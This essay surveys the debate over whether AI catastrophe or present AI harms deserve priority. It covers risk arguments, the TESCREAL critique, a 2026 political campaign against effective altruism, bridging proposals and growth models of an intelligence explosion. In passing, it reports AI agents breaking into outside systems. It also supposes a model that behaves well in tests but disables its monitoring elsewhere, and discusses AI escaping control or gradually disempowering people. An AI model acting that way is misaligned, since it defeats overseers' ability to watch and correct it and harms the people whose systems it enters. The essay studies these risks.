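The philosopher Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly replied to the *Nature* editorial within weeks. Connelly was then the director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Price had been its academic director. In *Nature and the Machines* (2023), they called it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about two things at once, and urged the journal to reconsider.

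Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Emergency departments follow this principle when they test many healthy people with chest pain, because sending home one patient with a heart attack is much worse than doing an unnecessary test. Criminal courts instead require strong proof before they convict, because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. In both cases the burden of proof depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

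Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the day before that cold weather could make the rubber seals in the boosters fail, and managers overruled them. NASA's management aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers estimated the real risk at about 1 in 100.

Price suggests commercial aviation as a very rough safety standard for AI. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, the risk is about one in 10 million per flight. Even a risk that small, applied to the whole of humanity, would mean an expected loss of 800 lives (8 billion ÷ 10 million). Price concludes that a case for setting the danger aside would have to be extremely strong, and that the editors of *Nature* could not have had one. A speculative risk may still be far greater than one in 10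 million, so calling the risk speculative is not enough to justify setting it aside.

The critics have several answers, though they don't name Price. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that unknowns multiply the further ahead we forecast, until planning around them becomes impractical. Narayanan and Kapoor add that estimating a probability requires either a record of similar events, as car insurers have, or an exact model, as in poker. Estimates of AI risk have neither and often differ by orders of magnitude. Price thinks this is a difference of degree, since the *Challenger* engineers had no large trials either. But those engineers had designed the part that failed and knew how cold affected it.

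Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if the true risk may be zero and further research could settle the matter. They put catastrophic misalignment in this category. The risk from the asteroid YR4 was also speculative. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later observations resolved the uncertainty. The risk of nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because it depends on events that nobody can observe in advance.

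The example supports Price at least as much as it supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Although the risk from YR4 was speculative, astronomers watched it closely until they knew more. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to creating a category of speculative risk and then giving it low priority. Narayanan and Kapoor do, however, want governments to fund research that reduces the uncertainty, so in practice they are closer to Price than to the *Nature* headline.

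Their best answer is that Price's principle supports watching a danger but does not show governments which policy would reduce it. Restricting powerful AI to a few companies might prevent a catastrophe, or it might concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on the same vulnerable systems. Either choice carries a small probability of disaster. Price has a good reply to people who want to stop discussing extinction, but he does not argue that preventing it should come before addressing present harms. He recommends working on both.

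### If catastrophe were likely

If there were a one-in-ten chance of an AI catastrophe within 20 years, and people could reduce it, the argument from evidence would be much weaker, because it is mainly a reason to doubt that the chance is so high. The Dutch files would still be better evidence than any forecast, but a tenfold difference in quality would not outweigh a danger to billions of people. The argument from tractability would also be weaker. Work on present harms might still be more likely to succeed, but with so many lives at stake, even a modest reduction in the risk would do more good.

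If the warnings were credible, critics could no longer call them hype, but the argument about power would become stronger in one respect, because it would be even more dangerous to let companies write their own rules for machines that might kill people. The case for prevention would still hold, but governments would start with measures that also reduce the larger danger, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection. A rule that helped only against present harms would need another justification.

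Justice could provide that justification. The argument from justice would no longer show that present harms deserve the largest share of new money, since a catastrophe would also kill the victims of those harms. But debts to those victims would remain. For example, the Dutch government would still owe compensation to the parents it had wrongly accused, however likely AI was to kill them one day.

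## Criticism of the movements themselves, by AI ethics researchers and by the Trump administration

Two groups criticize the people who worry about AI catastrophe and their ideas, which is a separate matter from whether present harms should come first. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace the worry to movements they consider descendants of eugenics, the attempt to "improve" humanity by controlling who has children. The Trump administration and its allies attack effective altruism as an un-American ideology that would hold back the country's AI.

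### The TESCREAL bundle

While writing a paper on the beliefs behind the race to build AGI, Gebru and Torres kept finding the same people in several movements. Nick Bostrom, for example, was a transhumanist who had taken part in the Extropian movement of the 1990s. He also expected a singularity, helped to found longtermism and had close ties to the rationalists and effective altruists. Listing the movements repeatedly made the paper unmanageable, Torres recalled in 2023 in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, so the two proposed an acronym. Their paper came out in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. Torres had spent years in the longtermist community.

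| Ideology | Central idea | Link that Gebru and Torres offer |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to become "posthuman" | Julian Huxley championed the idea in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society in 1959 |
| Extropianism | Intelligence and order should expand without limit | The Extropy Institute (1988) was the first organised group of modern transhumanists |
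| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will bring about the singularity | An Extropian coined the word in 1991 |
| Cosmism | Posthumans and AIs should spread through the universe and re-engineer it | Ben Goertzel, who wrote *A Cosmist Manifesto*, co-edited the first book on AGI |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better | Eliezer Yudkowsky, once an Extropian, founded LessWrong |
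| Effective altruism | People should use evidence to do the most good | Its donors funded OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Longtermism | The far future is a key moral priority | Bostrom and other leading longtermists count a posthuman future as part of humanity's potential |

Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025) explains how Gebru and Torres connect eugenics to AI. The first wave of eugenics began with the Victorian scientist Francis Galton. Its supporters wanted people with traits they admired to have more children, and "unfit" people to have fewer. A second wave followed in the 1990s, when genetic engineering raised the prospect of changing human traits within one generation. Its supporters deny any connection with the prejudices of the first. Gebru and Torres doubt this and treat the TESCREAL movements as the leading example of the second wave.

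The claimed descent from eugenics is convincing for transhumanism, since Huxley belonged to both movements. It is much less convincing for effective altruism, which grew out of an argument about famine relief and whose donors buy bed nets to prevent malaria, not to improve the human stock. Gebru made a similar concession at the Truthdig event, saying that rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists need not be transhumanists, although the longtermists seemed to her very much like them. She thought all seven groups shared a wish to maximise some kind of utility.

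The paper also includes evidence of discriminatory attitudes, much of which appears in Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*. On the Extropian mailing list in 1996, leading figures ranked races by intelligence. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, described an internal scoring system that deducted points from candidates with an IQ of 100 and awarded them only for IQs above 120. This evidence is more damaging than the family tree, because the scoring system would be objectionable even if the movements had no historical link to Galton. But a few examples cannot show that such attitudes are "pervasive", which is what Gebru and Torres claim.

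Critics cite funding as evidence of the movements' link to the AI industry. The investor Peter Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. Thiel, Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn were early backers of DeepMind. Anthropic raised $704 million within a year of its founding, mostly from Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX. People with these beliefs therefore helped start the AI race. That does not explain who keeps it going, since profit alone could account for Microsoft's reported $10 billion investment in OpenAI. Some of the links are also weak. Globaia's list of payments includes $5.16 million for Musk's company xAI, but that money went to the Center for AI Safety, whose director advises xAI.

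### Utopia, apocalypse and "safety"

Gebru and Torres observe that the same people often promise that AGI will end disease and warn that it may kill everyone. They call these stories two sides of the same coin. Both assume a machine with godlike powers, and both can be used to justify building it, either to gain its benefits or to avert disaster by making sure the right people build it first. This description fits Anthropic's bet that safety-minded developers should be at the frontier, but not Yudkowsky, who wants nobody to build such a machine.

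They also argue that the language of safety helps companies evade accountability, because a company can present itself as protecting humanity from extinction while it sells unsafe products and gathers power. Their examples include Kenyan workers who earned as little as $1.32 an hour labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI's filters. When an interviewer asked Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute about present harms such as biometric surveillance, he answered that once we are all extinct, such issues "cease to even matter".

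They propose building only well-defined systems, because engineers test a product against the specific job it has to do, and they can't do that for a system meant to do everything. In 2022 Meta advertised its language model Galactica as able to summarise academic papers, solve maths problems and more. The company withdrew the public demonstration after three days because users had got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects from crushed glass to antisemitism.

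A system can have a definite purpose and still be unsafe, like the hospital tool for predicting sepsis and the Dutch model for flagging benefit claims. But because the sepsis tool had one clear task, researchers could measure how often it failed. The proposal would also rule out the systems that people fear will cause a catastrophe, so on this point the movements' harshest critics want nearly the same thing as their most pessimistic members.

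### Brennan's reply

In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, the writer Ozy Brennan argues that the acronym hides the disagreements that matter most. Brennan compares Yudkowsky with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whom Gebru and Torres also count as a TESCREAList. Yudkowsky would halt AI research indefinitely because he believes nobody knows how to build an AGI that would not wipe out humanity. Andreessen believes that people who delay AI will be to blame for deaths among the sick and hungry.

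Brennan accepts that the two men share some unusual premises, such as the beliefs that human minds are not unique and that intelligences descended from ours should spread across the stars. A medieval peasant would notice similar common ground between Republicans and Democrats, who both think citizens should choose their leaders by voting. The label is useful for pointing out these shared premises to outsiders, but Brennan argues that Torres wrongly writes as if anyone who holds one of the seven views must hold them all.

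Torres also worries about what the movements' thought experiments might justify, such as torturing one person to spare an enormous number of people a speck of dust in the eye. Brennan replies that moral philosophers of every school discuss repugnant cases and that hardly anyone acts on them. People who work on AI risk mostly think powerful AI is coming soon, and no significant number of them have organised their lives around a one-in-a-billion chance. But more than ten years before the Truthdig event, someone who had been to an effective altruism conference told Gebru that even a minuscule chance of extinction made AI the top priority, because there would be so many people in the future.

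Brennan gives two different accounts of what the dispute is really about. Early in the essay, Brennan says it is about facts, since a longtermist who saw no danger in AI would worry more about climate change than most people do. By the end, Brennan says it is "entirely and exclusively" about what utopia should look like. The second account is closer to what Torres has written. In an article quoted on DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Torres writes that effective altruists' and accelerationists' visions of the future are "more or less identical". Torres had also said at the Truthdig event that the two camps differ mainly in how likely they think AGI is to kill everybody.

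That answers Brennan only in part. Someone who rejects a posthuman future altogether will see Yudkowsky and Andreessen as disagreeing only about how to reach the same bad outcome. But their disagreement is almost all that matters to a government deciding whether to allow the next large training run. According to Brennan, Torres prefers a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which is much closer to Yudkowsky's policy than to Andreessen's.

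### From a resignation to a slogan

Conservative criticism of effective altruism grew for months before the administration took it up. In February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic to drop its restrictions on military use of its models or lose a $200 million contract. The Dossier's *The Pentagon, Anthropic, and The Battle For AI Control* complained that effective altruists think their moral calculations entitle them to override constitutional processes. In July Compact's *misanthropic altruism* attributed the movement's success partly to a modern distrust of loyalty to nation, religion and family.

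On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He called for a pause and wrote that those who develop AI sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the decade ends. The post had 170 million views within weeks, according to the pseudonymous right-wing researcher DataRepublican, in *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned*. Singer recounts that three days after the resignation, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk broadly agreed. Right-wing users on X suspected a campaign, looked up who funded the organisations involved and kept coming across effective altruism.

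The administration responded within days. On 14 September Trump told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax". By the next day the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, had posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, told Fox News that the push for AI safety "comes from a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former "AI czar", was by then describing organisations linked to effective altruism as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

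On 16 September (Mathur, 2026, *P(doom)*), an account linked to the department posted that the United States would "NEVER be an effective altruist country". A day later, *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. Hegseth called effective altruism "defective altruism".

The following week a memo began to circulate in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy and published parts of it on 24 September in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. Its author was a political adviser to Trump who does not work in the White House, though news reports often call it a White House memo. The adviser wrote that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that it prefers "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". A passage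 on "the Anthropic knot" covers the Amodeis and Holden Karnofsky. The adviser also mentioned abortion, veganism and civil rights for "digital minds", without tying any of these to Amodei.

The line about shrimp has some basis. Researchers at Rethink Priorities, a think tank close to the movement, have published estimates of the "moral weight" of different species. DataRepublican reads these estimates as equating 32 shrimp with one human, but acknowledges that the researchers did not mean them as ratios of absolute worth. Wanting farmed shrimp to suffer less is also very different from preferring them to families.

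### China, growth and unelected influence

The administration's main argument is that the outlook of the AI safety community would make the United States fall behind China. This is a serious objection to America slowing down alone. Singer says that no company or country wants to be left behind, and that the problem is how to slow down everywhere at once. But the argument doesn't show that whoever builds powerful AI first could control it. Trump denies that there is a danger. He has written that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026).

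Trump and his allies also regard the warnings as an obstacle to the economy and the stock market, according to ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026). Trump has alleged a conspiracy against data centres that benefits only China. Lost growth is a cost of slowing AI development and has to be weighed against the risk, but like the argument about China, it is not evidence of how large that risk is.

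The complaint about unelected influence comes more from the administration's allies than from officials. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, compared the preoccupation with AI safety to Marxism-Leninism. He wrote that in both, a small group claims special knowledge of where history is going and concludes that it must restrain everyone else for their own good.

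This criticism is partly right. Voters did not choose Anthropic's executives, who should not settle national policy on weapons or surveillance. But a company that refuses to sell a service is not making law, and the government can buy from another company. The decision to build ever more powerful AI as fast as possible also rests with a few unelected people. The public is closer to the supposed vanguard than to Sankar on the pace of development. In an Ipsos poll that Singer cites, published in March 2026, 66% of American adults agreed that AI development should slow down.

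### Singer and The Economist

Singer at first took the slogan for satire. He argues that the administration has misunderstood a movement that aims to save lives, reduce suffering and prevent catastrophes. GiveWell estimates that donations to the charities it recommends will save more than 340,000 lives. Singer considers the memo a smear because its author exaggerated Singer's importance to the movement and dug up his most controversial opinions without showing that they had influenced the movement. In the Associated Press's *Peter Singer, a champion of effective altruism* (2026), he says that treating effective altruism as all about AI safety is "a complete mischaracterization".

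This defends the movement's character, but somebody who admires bed nets can still think its AI policy is wrong. Jamil (2026) addresses the policy more directly in a second reply, *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, published in Singer's newsletter. Jamil points out that effective altruists warned a decade ago that AI might not do what people want, and that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic have since broken into outside systems. Those incidents support the warning about control, but the prediction that AI could cause human extinction needs much more evidence.

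*The Economist*, in an editorial reprinted by the Hindustan Times, called the movement "admirable, but dangerous". It said that critics of AI doomerism find it easier to "play the nerd than the ball", and that accusations of fanaticism and cultishness are too crude. It credited effective altruists with repeatedly predicting AI's rapid progress, and said that many recent incidents resemble scenarios posted on their blogs years ago. It agreed with the conservatives on one point, that the movement's moral calculations leave too little room for keeping promises and looking after one's family.

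### Similar evidence, opposite policies

On 18 September 2026, during the administration's campaign, Torres (2026) called effective altruism "a dangerous cult" in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* and warned that Anthropic's share sale would bring the movement billions of dollars. Less than a week later, news outlets reported the memo's description of a cultish movement with Anthropic at its centre.

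Critics on both sides now raise the charge of eugenics. At the Truthdig event, Torres cited a book in which Singer defended the killing of some disabled newborns. The Dossier's *What Is Effective Altruism—and Why Is It Awful?* also criticises Singer's views on infanticide and says his way of valuing human life "skates very closely along eugenics lines".

The two groups of critics want opposite things. Gebru and Torres, who see the warnings as a cover for building AGI, want companies to answer for the harm they do and to stop building systems that nobody can test. Sacks sees the warnings as a scheme to prevent AGI. He objects that groups linked to effective altruism are pushing for tougher regulation, which he thinks would make America less competitive. The movement's donors have funded both AI companies and safety research, so each side can cite payments that fit its account.

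Donor ties can also link the movement to its opponents. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* notes that effective altruists and the technological right overlap, and it names Thiel and Musk as funders of parts of the movement. Thiel, the early patron of Yudkowsky's institute, also co-founded Palantir, whose chief technology officer now compares AI safety to Leninism. Past donations are evidently a poor guide to the government policies that recipients, or even donors, will later support.

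### Where a belief comes from and whether it is true

Both groups suggest that the source of the warnings is a reason to distrust them. Rejecting a claim merely because of its origin is called the genetic fallacy. Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical ideas of correlation and regression, partly to study heredity. Researchers now use those methods to detect racial bias in software. The methods work regardless of Galton's aims, and anyone can check the mathematics. A reader can likewise examine each premise of the argument for an intelligence explosion without knowing who first proposed it.

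Origins matter more when people have to take a claim on trust. Toby Ord's estimate of a 1-in-10 chance of existential catastrophe from AI rests largely on his judgement, so it is fair to ask what shaped that judgement. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is extremely dangerous, and then hears an expert warn about it. If the expert would give the warning 90% of the time when the danger is real and 30% of the time when it is not, the reader's estimate should rise:

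0.1 × 0.9 ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 25%

Now suppose the reader learns that the expert's employer profits from alarm, so the expert would have given the warning 90% of the time whether or not the danger is real. The warning is then not evidence either way, so the estimate returns to 10% but does not fall below it. Exposing a motive can cancel the support that a person's word gave to a claim, but a critic needs evidence about AI to show that the claim is false.

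In *The Resurgent Doomers*, the conservative broadcaster Erickson contends that Anthropic wanted regulation to hold back its competitors before its share sale. That motive is plausible for a chief executive who calls for rules his company could afford to follow, but less so for Coxon, who left the company. The same suspicion applies to the other side, since Huang sells the chips that a slowdown would leave unsold, and the administration wants a rising stock market before the midterm elections.

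If fifty researchers independently conclude that AI is dangerous, that is strong evidence, but it is much weaker if they all read the same forum, took the same career advice and live on grants from the same foundation. People also tend to enter AI safety because they are already worried, so a survey of the field will find more worry than the evidence alone would produce. This caution about agreement is the most useful thing to take from the TESCREAL paper's long lists of names. It applies less to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had made their names in mainstream AI research before they began warning about AI's dangers.

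Trump also argues against the warnings about AI by pointing to who makes them. He wrote that the people who say AI will destroy the world are the same people who said it about climate change, which he also calls a hoax. Climate change is real, so the comparison gives no reason to dismiss the warnings about AI, although a record of false alarms would be a legitimate reason to discount them.

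## Positions that reject the choice between present and future risks

Most people in this debate assume that present harms and AI catastrophe compete for attention, and argue about which should come first. A smaller group of researchers rejects this division. Some think it is confused, and others think both sides could support the same laws even if their reasons differ. One philosopher argues that present harms could add up to a catastrophe.

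### What "near-term" and "long-term" run together

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, complain that researchers use these two labels for several different things at once. They separate four dimensions:

- **Capabilities:** how advanced an AI system has to be to cause the harm.
- **Impacts:** whether the effects on society are immediate or lie much further in the future.
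- **Certainty:** how well researchers understand the harm.
- **Extremity:** how large the harm could be.

Each dimension is a matter of degree, and a risk can be near on one and distant on another, as these examples show:

| Risk | Capability needed | When the harm occurs | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A benefits agency's model wrongly flags families for fraud | Existing systems | Already | Well documented | Thousands of families |
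| Software that depends on personal data gradually changes what people expect to keep private | Existing systems | Over decades | Uncertain | Whole societies |
| A superintelligence escapes human control | Well beyond today's systems | Unknown | Speculative | Everyone |

The privacy example belongs to neither camp, because the technology already exists but its worst effects are still to come. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two labels have led researchers to neglect such cases.

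The labels also lead people to misunderstand what they disagree about. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed Nick Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument does not depend on superintelligence being close. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, the actual disagreement between Etzioni and Bostrom was about how important and tractable work on the problem was at the time.

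They suspect that the divide comes largely from a tension between how certain a harm is and how extreme it is, because researchers tend to understand the largest possible harms least. But some people choose their subject for moral reasons. Someone who believes in helping the worst off first may work on fairness whatever the evidence about superintelligence turns out to be.

A compromise is to study the effects AI could have in the next 5 to 15 years, as the University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* recommends. It is hard to predict what a new technology will do, and by the time its effects are obvious it is often too late to change them. Effects 5 to 15 years away may be near enough to predict while there is still time to influence them. This works only if current trends are a fair guide to AI a decade from now, which is harder to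 assume the faster AI improves.

### Agreement without shared reasons

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argue that researchers on each side could also learn from the other. Policies and collaborations that begin now could affect how people handle much more advanced systems, so they should matter to anyone worried about those systems. People who work on current problems could in turn use the other side's experience of forecasting. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation between factions focused on near-term and long-term artificial intelligence*, had already suggested joint projects, such as persuading more AI researchers to care about how their work affects society.

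Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, explain how people could cooperate without settling their differences. They borrow from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorised agreement", in which the parties agree on what to do but not necessarily on why. Such agreements suit urgent problems when the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is one example, since a Christian and an atheist can both support its ban on torture while disagreeing about why torture is wrong.

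Stix and Maas propose rules on AI systems that manipulate people or shape what they see. Someone concerned with present harms would support such rules to protect privacy and limit the power of technology companies. A longtermist might support them because a government with such systems could lock in its values for a very long time. Stix and Maas also propose cooperation on military AI, disinformation and the publication of research that people could misuse.

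Their case rests partly on history. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar and set shared standards for genetic engineering. American scientists who opposed anti-missile defences helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty that limited them. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, quarrelled in public in the early 2000s and missed a chance to influence policy. These cases suggest that governments listen to experts who agree. They are weaker evidence for agreement among experts whose reasons differ, because the scientists in the missile campaign shared a theory of how nuclear deterrence worked.

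Stix and Maas acknowledge three weaknesses in the agreement. It can break down when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out how far it extends. It can also cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. And it may be too vague to be useful. For example, agreeing on "responsible AI development" doesn't settle which tests a product must pass to be certified.

### How present harms could add up to a catastrophe

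In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) challenges the assumption that present harms and existential risks are separate categories. A decisive risk is the possibility of one sudden event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, that causes extinction or permanent decline. An accumulative risk builds up through many smaller harms, which weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

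Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040:

1. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda become so common that rational public debate is almost impossible.
2. Criminals take over household devices and use them to attack power grids and communication networks. AI also makes it easier to design pathogens.
3. Democracies as well as dictatorships use AI for mass surveillance. People censor themselves and lose trust in their institutions.
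4. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. The richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs.
5. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Financial markets, which were already unstable, collapse, and riots follow.
6. People no longer know which information to trust, so efforts to restore order fail. Faults in AI systems spread to hospitals and communications.
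7. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

The early steps would be bad but survivable, so the danger depends on how they combine. Suppose a society can recover from any shock smaller than 10 units. Each year AI harms remove 1 unit of this capacity, and repairs restore 0.8. After 30 years the capacity has fallen to 4, so a shock of 5, once survivable, is now fatal. If repairs restored the full unit every year, the damage would not accumulate.

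*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticizes Kasirzadeh's scenario for assuming that feedback only makes matters worse and that hardly anyone resists effectively. People who lose their jobs or their privacy may protest, form parties and demand new laws, which could slow or reverse the spread of AI. Kasirzadeh does allow for temporary recoveries, but the scenario depends on damage outpacing repair for decades, and Kasirzadeh gives no reason to expect this.

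Another objection is that humanity has survived and recovered from the collapse of past civilisations. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread around the world, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it gives little support to the idea that the damage would be permanent.

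A sceptic could also say that Kasirzadeh has relabelled present harms as existential to make them sound more important. The best answer would be a correct prediction. If the harms compound, places that suffer from several of them should take longer to recover from a blackout than the harms' separate effects would suggest, and recovery times should lengthen as the harms grow. Ecologists treat slow recovery as a possible sign that an ecosystem is close to a tipping point. Kasirzadeh concedes that researchers still need thresholds, early-warning signals and computer simulations, so for now the idea is a hypothesis with no estimate of its probability.

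*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a narrower version that would be easier to test, in which useful AI spreads through the economy, replaces workers and leaves people unable to afford basic necessities. Economists can measure employment and income at each stage, and governments can interrupt the process by supporting people who lose their jobs.

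Some people who worry about superintelligence have long considered slow routes to catastrophe too. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) quotes Bostrom's 2002 warning that evolutionary development could slowly erode humanity's core values. It describes a similar process in which people lose influence as AI takes over more of the economy, culture and government, without the need for a final shock. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) uses the term "accumulative" more loosely, for any risk that builds up through everyday use of AI, whether or not it is existential.

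The distinction affects policy. Kasirzadeh would meet decisive risks with central controls, similar to those on nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she wants regulators in each sector to share data, as financial regulators do to spot crises that could spread between banks. But she accepts that not every social harm could contribute to a collapse. A biased hiring tool can ruin someone's career without weakening a power grid, and the reason to fix it is that it is unfair.

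### One field for all harms

Harding and Kirk-Giannini want to remove the division by counting all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems as AI safety.

They argue that this definition fits the research better than one limited to future catastrophes. Most technical work in AI safety consists of experiments on existing models, and the same methods often apply to large and small harms. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training data contained such material. Roytburg and Miller find similar overlaps. For instance, ethics researchers who study transparency and safety researchers who study interpretability are both trying to understand what happens inside opaque models.

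Harding and Kirk-Giannini also think a broad definition of AI safety would prevent more harm. If the field covered only future catastrophes, two papers could report the same experiment, but only the one whose authors claimed it would help with future systems would count as safety research. Governments seeking advice on safety would also be less likely to listen to experts on discrimination or privacy. Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend shared conferences and journals, and say that AI companies should not keep separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

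People who fear catastrophe may worry that this would lower the priority of their work. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that such work would lose only its automatic priority. If it prevented more harm than other projects, it would still come first, though they suspect it would not.

This is a sensible way to organise a field, but the hardest part is judging each project on its merits. To compare a project on biased software with one on loss of control, a funder still has to estimate the chance of catastrophe and decide how much future people count. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also admit that justice for people whom AI has harmed is a different goal from reducing harm. Many defenders of putting present harms first care about that justice as much as they care about reducing harm.

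### Measures both sides can support

Both sides have reasons to support several of the same laws:

| Measure | Reason based on present harms | Reason based on catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Regulators can see when the same fault harms people in many places | Near misses may give warning of a much larger failure |
| Independent audits | Outsiders can check a system for discrimination | Outsiders can check whether a company's safety tests are any good |
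| Liability | Injured people can claim compensation | Companies have a financial reason to take fewer risks |
| Whistleblower protection | Staff can reveal harm that victims cannot see | Staff can reveal a danger before anyone is hurt |

Liability is the least useful of these against a catastrophe. A company cannot pay out more than it owns, and nobody could sue it after human extinction. Liability can still encourage caution by making smaller accidents expensive.

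Whistleblower protection suits both sides better. Suppose a law forbids companies and public agencies from firing employees who report serious AI risks to a regulator, and cancels any confidentiality agreement that would prevent such reports. An engineer at a benefits agency notices that a model gives foreigners higher risk scores, as the Dutch model did. The affected families cannot know this, so without the engineer's report the agency might keep accusing innocent people for years.

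At an AI company, another engineer finds that a new model behaves well in official tests but tries to disable its monitoring in other settings. Nobody outside the company has been harmed, so there are no victims to complain and no accident to investigate. Managers may want to release the model before a competitor releases its own. The engineer's report could give the regulator time to act. People could support the law without agreeing on which of these cases was more important.

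They would have to agree on what counts as a serious risk. If the law protected only people who reported illegal conduct, the second engineer might lose her job, because building a dangerous model may be legal. If it covered only catastrophic risks, the first engineer would have no protection. Stix and Maas warn about this kind of gap, and each side has a reason to check the definition before supporting the bill.

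### Choices that remain

Shared measures do not remove every conflict. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined more than 3,500 papers from the two fields and found many common problems, although 95.4% of the papers hardly engage with the other field. They also found safeguards that interfere with each other. For example, some methods of reducing toxic language make a model more biased against marginalised groups. The study concentrates on problems that the fields could work on together and deliberately leaves out cases where their goals are incompatible.

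Causes with compatible goals can still conflict over money. Suppose a dollar of specialised work does 1 unit of good for its own cause, while a dollar of shared work does 0.6 units for each. A donor who values both causes equally gets 1.2 units from shared work and 1 from specialised work. A donor who thinks preventing catastrophe is ten times as important gets 6.6 units from shared work and 10 from specialised work. On these figures, shared work is better only if the donor values the preferred cause less than 1.5 times as much as the other.

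A single bill can contain rules for both kinds of harm, but each added rule may lose it votes. A law that applies only to models trained with enormous computing power would not have covered the small model in the Dutch benefits scandal, but a law covering every AI system would need far more inspectors, and many more businesses would oppose it. If the sponsors have to drop something to pass the bill, one side will lose rules it wanted.

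Careers are even harder to divide. A computer scientist who learns to interpret a model's internals may be able to use that skill to study both bias and deception. But someone who spends ten years interviewing families harmed by welfare software cannot spend those years testing whether models help people make pathogens. A large field can do both by dividing the work, though each researcher still has to choose. Prunkl and Whittlestone accept that priorities will differ and ask researchers to state the assumptions behind theirs.

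## Would self-improving AI produce an intelligence explosion?

The priority that AI catastrophe deserves depends partly on how fast AI would improve once AI systems did most of the research. People debating whether an intelligence explosion is likely use equations, the history of other technologies and, since November 2026, measurements from inside an AI company.

### The growth equation

Let I stand for the ability of an AI system, and suppose that the system does all the research that improves it. A common model is

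dI/dt = kIᵖ

The left side is the rate at which ability rises, k is a constant, and p describes how strongly ability speeds up further improvement. If p is below 1, ability keeps rising, but its percentage growth rate falls. If p is exactly 1, the percentage growth rate stays the same, so ability grows exponentially. If p is above 1, the percentage growth rate keeps rising, and ability reaches infinity in a finite time.

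If p = 2, k = 1 per year and I = 1 at the start, the solution is I = 1/(1 − t), with t in years. Ability doubles in the first six months and reaches 10 after about eleven months. It reaches 100 less than four days before the year ends and 1,000 about nine hours before. The solution becomes infinite at one year.

Other values of p, with the same k and the same starting point, give these results:

| p | Ability after 1 year | Ability after 10 years |
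|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 36 |
| 0.9 | 2.59 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 2.72 | About 22,000 |
| 1.1 | 2.87 | Infinite |
| 2 | Infinite | Infinite |

After one year, the systems with p = 0.9 and p = 1.1 differ by about 10%. After ten years, the p = 0.9 system has grown about a thousandfold, and the p = 1.1 system no longer has a finite value.

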